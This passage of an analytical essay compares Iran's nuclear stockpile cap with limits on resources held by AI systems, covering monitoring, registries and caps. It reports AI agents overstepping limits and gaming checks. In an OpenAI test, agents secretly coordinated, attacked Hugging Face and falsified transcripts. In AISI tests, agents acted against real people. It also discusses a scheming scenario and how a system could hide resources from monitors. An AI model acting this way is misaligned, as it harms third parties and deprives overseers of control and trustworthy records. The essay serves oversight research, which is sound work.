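Brewer and Miller blame the American withdrawal for Iran's nuclear advances. The timing supports them, because Iran complied for more than two years while it received sanctions relief and broke the cap only after losing most of that relief. Iran said its early breaches were reversible and were meant to press the other parties to restore the relief.

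Opponents of the agreement reply that it only postponed the problem, since the centrifuge limits would have started to expire after ten years and the cap after fifteen. Opponents also point out that enrichment to 20 and 60 per cent began in 2021, as President Biden took office wanting to restore the agreement. They argue that Iran took advantage of a president who was less willing to punish it.

Iranian officials cite attacks as well as sanctions as reasons for raising enrichment. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 per cent after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Iran announced enrichment to 60 per cent two days after an explosion at its Natanz plant in April 2021. It blamed Israel for both attacks.

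The withdrawal best explains why Iran broke the cap in 2019. It explains less about how far Iran went later, because Iran could have exceeded 300 kg without enriching to 60 per cent. We also cannot know whether Iran would have accepted new limits when the old ones expired.

### The strikes and the lost count

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had violated its inspection obligations. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. Using satellite images, the IAEA found extensive damage at Natanz and expected very significant damage at Fordow.

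But the attacks also left the IAEA unable to give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's uranium stock, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The agency had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. Satellite images had shown regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. Inspectors did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was.

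The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. That June, Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the fate of the uranium stock to a final agreement, with dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision among the possible methods. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of an IAEA report, says that Trump declared the memorandum void three weeks after the signing.

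In September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action there as unlikely, because Russia and China oppose the decision and have vetoes. Snapback was not an option either, since Britain, France and Germany had already used it to restore UN sanctions in September 2025.

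As of mid-November 2026, inspectors could not locate the 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This does not prove that Iran has moved the material into a weapons programme. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that nothing indicated Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. The attacks may therefore have stopped the stock from growing while making it impossible to check.

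Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2025), in *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, blamed the American and Israeli strikes for the loss of inspection. Western governments blame Iran's refusal to let inspectors back into the damaged sites. Each account explains part of the loss. Iran had ended much of the monitoring in February 2021 and removed cameras and other equipment in June 2022, so the IAEA had already lost track of Iran's centrifuge production. But inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants two days before Israel attacked.

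### What restrained Iran

While the 2015 agreement was working, Iran faced a cap on its uranium stockpile, frequent inspections, the possibility of attack, and sanctions relief if it complied. In 2018, the United States withdrew from the agreement and took away much of the sanctions relief, but the other three conditions remained. Iran broke the cap the following year. This suggests that sanctions relief was a large part of why Iran had kept to the cap, although the comparison is imperfect because the withdrawal also made Iran's relations with the United States more hostile.

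The cap gave the governments a shared definition of a breach and kept Iran far enough from a bomb that those governments had time to respond, but it did not give Iran a reason to comply. The inspectors made it riskier to divert uranium secretly, but from 2019 they recorded open breaches that they had no power to stop.

Threats of force may have contributed to Iran's caution in 2012 and 2013, but they did not prevent it from later enriching uranium to 60 per cent. The 2025 strikes worked more as denial than as punishment, because they damaged the machines Iran needed to enrich more.

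### Conditions for a workable limit

A limit on a total needs a unit that tracks the danger. For Iran, a weight in kilograms was useful only alongside the enrichment level, and everyone had to know whether it was the weight of the gas or of the uranium in it. A cap on what AI systems hold would have a similar problem, since the same amount of computing power is more useful to some systems than to others.

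A limit on a total also requires someone other than the challenger to do the counting, and the challenger has to keep letting inspectors in. Iran now has a reason to refuse. ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting* (2026), a partisan Iranian account, reports Iran's argument that the United States could use inspectors' information to choose targets. The Western reply is that no technical obstacle prevents inspectors from returning, which does not address Iran's fear. A defender who relies on both inspection and force has to persuade the challenger that openness will not make an attack easier.

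The count must also leave enough time to act. The 2015 agreement allowed up to 24 days to settle a dispute over access to a suspicious site, and snapback could take about 65 days more. With a breakout time of one year, that left roughly nine months to respond. By late 2021, Brewer and Miller put breakout time at about a month, so the same procedures could have finished about two months too late.

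Finally, the defender needs a response that it is willing to carry out and that does not destroy the limit it is enforcing. Snapback met part of this condition because no veto could stop it, but a government that had already restored its own sanctions had less left to threaten. The defender also has to keep providing what it promised in exchange for restraint. Iran may now see its uranium as too valuable a bargaining chip to give up for little in return. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that Iran's security chief says not even a particle will leave the country.

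These conditions come from one country, and several things changed at once, so the case cannot show how much each condition matters or whether a limit needs all of them. Pakistan is one comparison. In 1984, President Reagan asked its leader, Zia-ul-Haq, in a letter not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. By 1986, the head of the American arms control agency was warning the White House that Pakistan had broken this limit. But the United States was sending weapons through Pakistan to fighters resisting the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and it did not cut off aid to Pakistan until 1990, after Soviet troops had left. The limit was exact and American officials knew about the breach, but they considered Pakistan's help more important than enforcing the limit.

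## How an AI system gathering resources differs from a rival state

Iran could shut inspectors out of its nuclear plants because it controlled the sites. An AI system normally runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so people can check its holdings without its permission. They can read its records, cancel its passwords, switch it off or retrain it, and no government can do all of this to a rival state.

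Developers also have problems that governments rarely face. People usually give an AI system more resources because they expect to benefit, and they may come to depend on it. The table compares the positions of developers and governments.

| | Government facing a rival state | Developer facing an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The rival owns its ships and factories | The developer owns or rents the computers |
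| Records | Spies and inspectors see some of them | The developer keeps them and can read much of the system's reasoning |
| Effect of each gain | A loss from the start | Often a benefit at first |
| Reversing a gain | May take force | May take only a change of settings, unless people depend on the system |
| Identity of the challenger | A government with known leaders | Many copies, sometimes of several models |
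| Threats | Leaders have something to lose | Unclear what a system would lose |

### Noticing a gain and undoing it

In Maass's model, v is the probability that retaliation reverses a loss the defender knows about. For AI systems, we also need the probability that the defender notices the loss.

The Philippines quickly spotted the Chinese boats at Scarborough Shoal in 2012 but could not make China leave. Suppose a state notices every gain a rival makes and can reverse one in five. A developer that notices only one in five of its AI system's gains, but can reverse 95 per cent of those, reverses 19 per cent overall, slightly less than the state. To reverse more gains, the state needs more force or leverage and the developer needs better monitoring.

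*Progress Report* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives some evidence on both probabilities. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

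A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring software as a misbehaving AI might. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes. The models in the study needed to reason in readable text to do hard tasks, so METR thought these models would find the monitors very hard to beat. Developers would lose this advantage if later models could plan without writing their reasoning down.

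Governments have less direct access to AI systems than the companies that build them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies may keep their most advanced systems for internal use, where outsiders cannot see what they can do. They reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals and found that the word "deploy" could cover internal use in most of them. Some governments may therefore already have a legal basis for demanding records, but this is an interpretation of the wording and does not show that anyone has enforced the rules this way.

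### Accumulation inside an AI company

Stix and her co-authors, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also imagine a company that tells a highly capable system to improve the company's AI research. The system cuts the cost of training new models by two-thirds. The developers are impressed, so they give it harder work, more resources and more freedom to act on its own.

The system then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. It concludes that it needs more power, may quietly get around human rules, and must protect its goal from interference. Training rewards these methods when they work, so the system uses them more. Over time, it gains access to computing power, data centres, other agents and the models that will succeed it. By the time the developers find out, millions of copies may be working in thousands of roles across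 the company.

An AI system's early gains resemble Rákosi's, since its developers agree to each one. The sequence fits Maass's definition of salami tactics once the system starts taking what nobody gave it, for example by making hidden copies of itself. A hidden copy is an unusual fait accompli because the developers don't know there is anything to accept or reverse.

The scenario assumes that researchers have not learned to prevent "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers do not share. Stix and colleagues say that experiments had so far produced only some incompetent forms of scheming. The least certain step is from getting around obstacles in a particular task to seeking power in general, because training might reward the first without producing the second.

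If the scenario is right, defenders may also have less time than governments usually do. In one illustration, AI algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but nine times as efficient when an AI system does the research itself. A company that reviewed its systems annually would then face two years' worth of change, at the normal rate, at each review.

### Why people leave the resources in place

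In the earlier example from Maass's model, the defender faced a present loss of 2 and later losses of 4, for a total of 6. If the company gives an AI system extra computing power, it might instead gain 2 now and face the same later losses of 4, for a net loss of only 2. If withdrawing the computing power has a 95 per cent chance of preventing the later losses, it prevents an average loss of 3.8 but gives up the gain of 2. The company should therefore withdraw it only if the loss from the disruption is less than 1.8.

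The company may also bear only part of the harm. If outsiders would bear half of it, the company expects to gain 2 and lose 2 by leaving the computing power in place, so it has no financial reason to withdraw it, even if doing so is free.

Depending on an AI system makes it harder to act against it later. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to invest less in learning skills that they think AI will soon replace. A firm that has let its engineers go could cancel a system's access in a minute, but it might need years to train people to do the system's work. A government that loses a reef to a rival does not have this reason to let the rival keep it.

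### Drift without an adversary

Kulveit and his co-authors describe a process, gradual disempowerment, that can happen without any AI system hiding its aims. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose business to one that does not, and a government that relies on people for defence and administration may fear falling behind other countries. People as a whole could lose influence even if each AI system does exactly what its operators ask.

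They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American output pays for labour, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, governments might become like those that live on oil revenue, which have less reason to listen to their citizens. But labour's share of output has been stable for over a century, so the 60 per cent figure does not show that this change has begun.

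Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem from one to the other. For example, if a government taxed AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend more on the state, and the state would depend less on them.

Deterrence only works on someone who would otherwise do the harm and might stop if threatened. In this scenario, the AI systems are doing what their operators ask, so punishing the systems would not address the cause. A government could threaten managers who delegate too much to AI, since they have money and careers to lose. But the penalty would have to outweigh the commercial advantage of delegating, and AI companies have an incentive to oppose such penalties. The government would also face pressure to delegate its own work.

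Limits on total holdings could still help, because they do not depend on anyone's intentions. Governments and companies could also use denial by withholding some kinds of authority from AI systems, however well the systems perform. To reverse a transfer of work, they would have to keep enough trained people to take it back. Kulveit and his colleagues propose measuring and limiting AI influence, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

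The two scenarios can overlap. A system with hidden aims has little need to take resources from a company that keeps handing them over, so it may never do anything that would trigger punishment. Limits on what the company hands over would restrict such a system even if nobody had discovered its aims.

People may also fail to notice the gradual change. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, use the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harm that builds up through continued use. They think safety assessments pay too much attention to dramatic catastrophes and single bad outputs. Gradual harm may involve no striking event, and it is hard to separate from other changes in people's lives. To measure it, researchers also have to choose a starting point, a period and an outcome.

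A four-week trial of chatbot use illustrates the difficulty of showing that AI caused a change. The type of chatbot and conversation that researchers assigned made no significant difference to participants' well-being. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this does not show that the chatbot harmed them, because unhappy people may use it more. Similarly, if managers make fewer decisions after their firm adopts AI, it may be hard to tell whether AI was the reason.

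Li and colleagues write about everyday use, mainly of chatbots, and not about what AI systems control. Their point that small things can matter more in combination is still relevant to counting holdings. Details that a user shares in separate conversations may reveal much more when someone puts them together. Similarly, a password and a payment account are more useful together than apart, so a count that lists them separately could understate what a system can do.

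### Agents acting together in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended them to work separately, but roughly 1,200 found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

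The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to complete in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for a general way to cheat the scoring, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. METR looked at 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack started, and found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

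The agents organised themselves to some extent. One of them sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' chance of passing. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Counting the copies of one model would therefore have missed part of the group.

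Counting each agent's resources separately would also have been misleading, because one agent could find a password and post it for hundreds of others to use. The agents also ran programs on computing power that another company's customer had rented and that OpenAI did not control. A developer loses some of its advantage over a challenger once a system can use somebody else's machines.

OpenAI's records made it much easier to prove a common effort than it was for the United States in the *Oil Platforms* case. METR had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included their reasoning. But it had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on other AI agents to read these records, and those readers made mistakes. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, though the falsifications METR found were only small tests.

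METR worked at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text. A government that could compel records would not need to accept such terms.

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, which is far more than a government can do to a hostile state. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. It could easily stop them once it understood what they were doing, but by then they had been exceeding their authority for about two months.

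Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident later in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI discovered the problem through general security monitoring, up to three days after the behaviour began. It ended all the runs within about an hour of the first security alert and has found no resulting harm outside the test.

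We cannot treat the 10 runs as 10 independent signs of the same tendency, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and some later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. This reuse means that ending a run does not necessarily remove what the agent obtained, which matters for anyone trying to limit holdings.

### Whether threats deter AI systems

A threat can deter an opponent that understands it, has something to lose and would do better by complying. An agent whose run is about to end loses little if someone shuts it down. Cumulative deterrence also depends on the opponent remembering earlier punishments, but a new copy of a model does not remember what happened to another copy unless it finds a record or developers include the lesson in its training.

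The agents in OpenAI's test did face a threat, since their instructions said that they would fail if they used anything but the permitted method. Within hours of setting up the board, they found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scoring system to check how they got the answers and disqualify them. METR believes that OpenAI was not making this check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

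The threat therefore seems to have discouraged the simplest form of cheating, even though it was empty. But the agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions and learn more about the scoring, rather than return to the permitted method, which would not have worked for many of them. This search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Hamas similarly switched from suicide bombings to rockets when the bombings became harder.

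The agents with impossible tasks had little reason to comply, because they would fail either way. Agents that thought they had already disqualified themselves had even less to lose, and recruiters used this to persuade them to take part in risky experiments. If the first offence already means complete failure, the threat can't deter a second. But this was a single incident, and nobody ran the same test without the threat, so we do not know how much of the behaviour the threat caused.

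A system with a long-term aim, like the one Stix and her co-authors imagine, should be easier to deter because it would lose more if the developers shut it down. It would also have more reason to hide. Suppose taking extra computing power is worth 10 to the system's aim and getting caught would set that aim back by 50. If the chance of getting caught is 30 per cent, the expected penalty is 15, so the system does better by not taking the computing power.

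Now suppose the system can spend 2 to hide the computing power it takes, which reduces the chance of getting caught to 5 per cent. The expected penalty falls to 2.5, so the system gains 5.5. Doubling the penalty to 100 would still leave it with a gain of 3. If the developers improved their monitoring so that hiding made no difference, the original penalty would be enough to deter it. When a system can hide what it has taken, better monitoring may help more than a harsher threat.

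Developers can also try to change the system's aims through training, which a state cannot do to a rival government. Unlike a threat, a penalty in training changes how the system behaves even if the system fears nothing. But developers can penalise only the behaviour they notice. If they notice clumsy attempts to take resources and miss skilful ones, they may train the system to take resources more skilfully.

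### The search for slow accumulation

None of the evidence from 2026 discussed here shows an AI system patiently gathering resources for a long-term purpose. METR reported in its review of March to June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority. But METR was "not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power" outside artificial scenarios.

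That review came before the July incidents, which were more serious, though the agents' motives were similar. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and AISI concluded that its agents were trying to complete the task it had given them. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

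A system that successfully hid what it was gathering would look much like one that was gathering nothing. Still, the lack of evidence that models are gathering resources is more informative than Hamas's quiet before October 2023, because researchers could read the models' reasoning and found the models weak at stealth. METR warned that rogue deployments that are harder to shut down would become substantially more plausible within months, so this reassurance may not apply to newer models.

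Some people doubt that the incidents reveal much about AI systems in ordinary use. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the developers' new tools. This is a poor explanation of the British case, since AISI is a government body and its report describes how AISI itself failed to monitor the test properly.

The evidence better supports the view that the test conditions encouraged the behaviour. AISI had turned off safeguards against hacking, given the agents internet access and not told them what they were forbidden to do there. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. AISI says it does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test.

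These conditions do not explain every case. Some of AISI's agents exceeded their authority even when they had the information to solve the task properly, and OpenAI's agents had clear instructions about the permitted method. The public would not normally use models in this way, as the sceptics say, but developers and testing bodies do. The accumulation that Stix and her colleagues fear would also start inside a company, where systems may have fewer safeguards and more access than the public versions.

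## Counting and capping what AI systems hold

A cap on what AI systems hold would need much of what made Iran's uranium cap work, including a unit of measurement that tracks the danger and an independent count. The holdings come in five kinds, and each needs its own unit.

| Holding | Possible unit | Who can count it | Possible response at a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Operations in training, or processor time in use | Developers and cloud companies | Extra safety duties, or refusal of more processor time |
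| Money | Dollars held and spent | Banks and payment companies | Refusal of the payment |
| Access rights | Permissions, weighted by what they open | The organisation that grants them | Expiry, or approval by a person |
| Running copies | Agents at work at one time | Whoever runs the servers | No new copies |
| Influence over decisions | Share of decisions or of work | Usually the company using the AI | Human sign-off, or a shift of resources |

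No law in force adds the five together. A single total would require rates for converting one into another, and those rates would depend on what a system already had.

### Computing power

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once the cumulative computing used to train it exceeds 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about a month. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will pass it, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the model is exempted, the developer must test it, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that do not comply.

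The threshold applies to the computation added up across stages of development. If the first training run takes 8 × 10^24 operations and the developer then uses 3 × 10^24 to produce artificial training data and train the model further, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A developer therefore cannot stay below it by training in stages, as a bank customer might split a deposit to stay under a reporting limit.

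The rule is looser when another company modifies the model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, that company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If three companies in turn each add 30 per cent of the original amount, none of them passes the threshold, although the total computing used has almost doubled. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still examine the whole series, as American regulators now may with serial acquisitions.

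The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model controls afterwards. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations is below it even if ten thousand copies manage bank accounts, while an unreleased model trained with 2 × 10^25 is above it. The same amount of computation also produces a more capable model as training methods improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the normal rate in the illustration by Stix and colleagues, a developer could match a 10^25 model a year later with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it, but someone must first notice that this is needed.

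Crossing the EU's threshold leads to extra testing and paperwork but does not oblige anyone to stop. This is a sensible response to a crude measure, because a false alarm does not cause a shutdown. But it also means that the EU has no cap of the kind Iran accepted.

To limit what an AI system controls after training, somebody has to count the processor time its agents use. Cloud companies already count processor time to bill their customers, and they can refuse requests above a quota. Processor time is probably the easiest of the five holdings to measure, but bills name the customer, not the AI system. When OpenAI's agents ran programs on computing power that another company's customer had rented, the use would have counted towards that customer's total instead of the agents' own.

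### Money and the common controller

Money is easy to count because it has an obvious unit and banks already keep the records. It is harder to decide whose money to add up. Suppose a company runs 1,000 purchasing agents and lets each hold at most $500. Together they can hold $500,000. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined holdings of all the agents under the same control. A pooled limit of $20,000 would leave the agents $20 each on average, or let forty of them hold the full $500 while the rest held nothing.

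The controller could then split itself into shell companies. Twenty-five of them with $20,000 each would bring the total back to $500,000, so the bank also has to know who owns each company.

A limit on balances doesn't count money the agent has already spent. An agent that receives $500 every morning and spends it on rented servers by evening never holds more than $500, but it spends $182,500 in a year. The limit should also cover cumulative spending, and the servers should be counted as part of the agent's computing power.

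In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose limits on groups of AI agents in future markets where agents trade with one another. They want to ensure that no "agent-holding entity or agent collective" builds up an outsized amount of power and computing. They worry that a group of modest agents might do what none of its members could do alone. For example, one agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a fourth assembles a financial report. They do not say how much would be outsized, so any regulator who adopted the idea would have to choose a number.

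They also suggest taxes. An agent would pay for burdens it places on others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive material, and might also pay a tiny fee each time it interacts with another agent. At a tenth of a cent per interaction, an agent that sent a million requests would owe $1,000, and one that sent a hundred would owe ten cents. The taxes would discourage very high volumes of activity but not cap them, because a system with enough money could pay and continue.

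They also propose a bond that an agent must deposit before it takes on high-stakes work, and forfeits if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. An agent may have nothing to lose, and the bond partly solves this problem because the owner who supplied it would lose the deposit. It would not help against a system that had stolen the deposit.

Kulveit and colleagues would go further and restrict what AI systems may own or which markets they may enter. They also suggest taxing AI-generated revenue progressively and using some of the money to subsidise human participation in important sectors. These measures would apply even when the owner is happy with everything the system does.

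### Registries and false identities

A pooled cap depends on a record of who controls which agents. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes giving every agent an unforgeable cryptographic identifier in a central directory. Before an agent could trade, its owner would have to prove their legal identity and link it to the identifier. The link would also cover agents that other agents helped to create. If a purchasing agent made 200 assistants, the assistants' money would still count towards the same owner's total.

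One person may pose as many people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, considers this problem for schemes that share out resources. It suggests requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person, either through an iris scan or through confirmation from people who have already been verified. This would stop a program from inventing a thousand customers, but it would be less effective against someone who paid a thousand real people for the use of their identities.

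The earlier paper also describes disposable identifiers, which an agent can create for a short task without registering anywhere. These identifiers can prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not who owns that agent. If regulators accepted them for payments, an owner could split its holdings among any number of them.

A registry covers only the agents that somebody registers. A misaligned system running on a stolen server would have no reason to sign up, just as Iran did not volunteer its plant at Fordow. Governments could outlaw dealings with unregistered agents, an option Tomašev and colleagues mention, and revoke the credentials of agents that broke the rules. This would make it harder for the system to buy anything, provided that banks and cloud companies checked credentials. Such denial works whether or not the system fears punishment, though the system might still get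 around it by hiring a person to act for it.

Common ownership also doesn't reliably show which agents are working together, because agents with different owners might cooperate. The same paper therefore recommends that the law treat a coordinated group as one accountable entity, much as it treats a corporation. Investigators would then have to prove the coordination. NATO would have to do the same with hackers and saboteurs, although AI agents may leave a fuller record.

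### Access rights and running copies

Counting passwords is a poor way to measure access, because one password may open the canteen menu and another the payroll. Organisations can do better by listing the permissions for each kind of work. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, an agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software lets it use only the tools and database tables that the role requires. Agents that run code are kept in a separate area from agents that hold data, and requests between them must pass through a monitored gateway. The gateway addresses the danger that individually harmless permissions could be powerful when combined.

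Stix and colleagues recommend something similar inside AI companies. Each company would set tiers of access to its most capable internal systems, based on who needs them, and create a team and a board to supervise their use. Because each company would still do its own counting, Stix and colleagues also want companies to share information about these systems with the relevant government agencies.

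Expiry dates could deal with access rights that outlast their purpose. Normally, an unused password keeps working until somebody notices it and cancels it. If every password lapsed after a week, somebody would have to ask to keep it, which in Maass's terms spares the defender the burden of acting. But a company cannot set an expiry date on an account that its agent has opened with a third party, like the accounts that later agents reused in the British tests.

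Developers can count the copies running on their own machines. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. The count needs to be read alongside what the agents are doing, since 30,000 agents sorting files are less worrying than 300 rewriting the monitoring software. Nobody can count all the running copies of a model that its developer has published for download, because anyone can run it on their own computer.

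Limits on growth can also fail if they apply to agents one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring how fast an agent creates new ones, and quarantining it or imposing strict quotas if it goes too fast. Suppose a rule allows every agent, including new ones, to create one agent a day. The group would double daily, and after ten days one agent would have become 1,024 without breaking the rule, so the limit has to apply to all of an agent's descendants together.

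### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on several things that AI systems should never do. Their statement has no legal force. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that "No AI system should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence." It also forbids a system to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

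The line on power addresses the danger directly, unlike the EU's threshold, but it has two of the weaknesses that Altman and Miller found in nuclear red lines. It is imprecise, because "unduly" has no agreed meaning. An agent that rents a second server to finish a job on time has increased its power, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the increase was undue. The line is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover power that people give a system. The rule on copying is clearer, but a company could approve each of 30,000 copies without breaking it.

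The statement calls for methods of testing the lines before there is a serious risk of crossing them. It also calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing or capability, and puts the burden of proof on developers. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

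Placing the burden of proof on developers would remove a difficulty that the United States faced in the *Oil Platforms* case, where it had to prove who was behind each attack. Developers hold the records, so they can supply the proof more easily. But a developer cannot show that a system will never "unduly" increase its power until the word is defined. Without a definition, a regulator might accept almost any assurance or reject every system. Limits on a system's money, processor time and copies would be cruder than the Beijing line but much easier to check.

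### Influence over decisions

Influence is the hardest of the five to count, and it matters most for a drift. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. Outside the economy, they suggest measuring how much popular culture AI produces and how complicated laws have become, since people lose influence over rules they cannot understand.

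Unsupervised spending is the most practical of these measures, because it is in dollars and accountants could check it. A count of decisions is easy to distort. If an AI system makes 95 of a firm's 100 weekly purchases and managers make the other five, the system may still account for only 10 per cent of the spending. If the system instead recommends all 100 purchases and a manager approves every one without reading it, the records would show no decisions by AI. The firm could count how often managers overrule the system, but a low count might only mean that its advice is good.

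Anthropic has published one of the few direct measurements of this kind. In September 2026, it reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint. At the "leads" level, one below the top, the system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work was fully autonomous, and over 90 per cent was at the "leads" level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

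A system that leads a task has not necessarily chosen it, so the index measures delegated work more than control. It is still a useful measure of dependence. The share rose by at least 25 percentage points in six months, and a count taken every February would not yet have registered any of that increase, which suggests that people should count more than once a year.

Anthropic compiled the index from internal messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-produced work carries risks. Suppose the rater correctly counts every task that Claude leads but wrongly adds one in ten of the others. A true share of 18 per cent would then appear as 26 per cent. The low figure for February is some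 evidence against an error this large, because a rater with that error rate would have reported about 10 per cent even if Claude had led nothing. This evidence is weaker if the rating model changed between the two measurements, or if borderline tasks became more common.

More fundamentally, a misaligned model could understate its own influence, and its developer might also prefer a particular answer. Outside raters would help with both problems. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own staff, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. This would be closer to the inspection of Iran's plants, except that the company could withdraw its invitation.

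Other measures do not need an AI rater. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of wages. Auditors could check this share against the accounts. But it might rise just because chips became more expensive, so it would work best alongside a record of how researchers spend their time, which the paper also proposes.

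Companies have begun to look for gradual behaviour as well as single bad acts. OpenAI now monitors sequences of actions by its agents. Anthropic says a monitor checks every action on its platform before the agent carries it out. In August, by the company's account, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. Mint reports that a second system reviews activity afterwards and is meant to catch, among other things, threats that develop slowly across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Software alone handles the rest, so a slow pattern that it missed would probably never reach a person.

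Anthropic's index measures but sets no limit. IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed how a limit might work. Experts would identify the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded one, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research or to new applications of existing AI. A company might accept this more readily than a complete halt. But new applications need running copies, and often access rights and money too, so a limit on one holding could increase three others. Iran did much the same when it limited its stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent but installed more centrifuges.

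### Open totals and secret triggers

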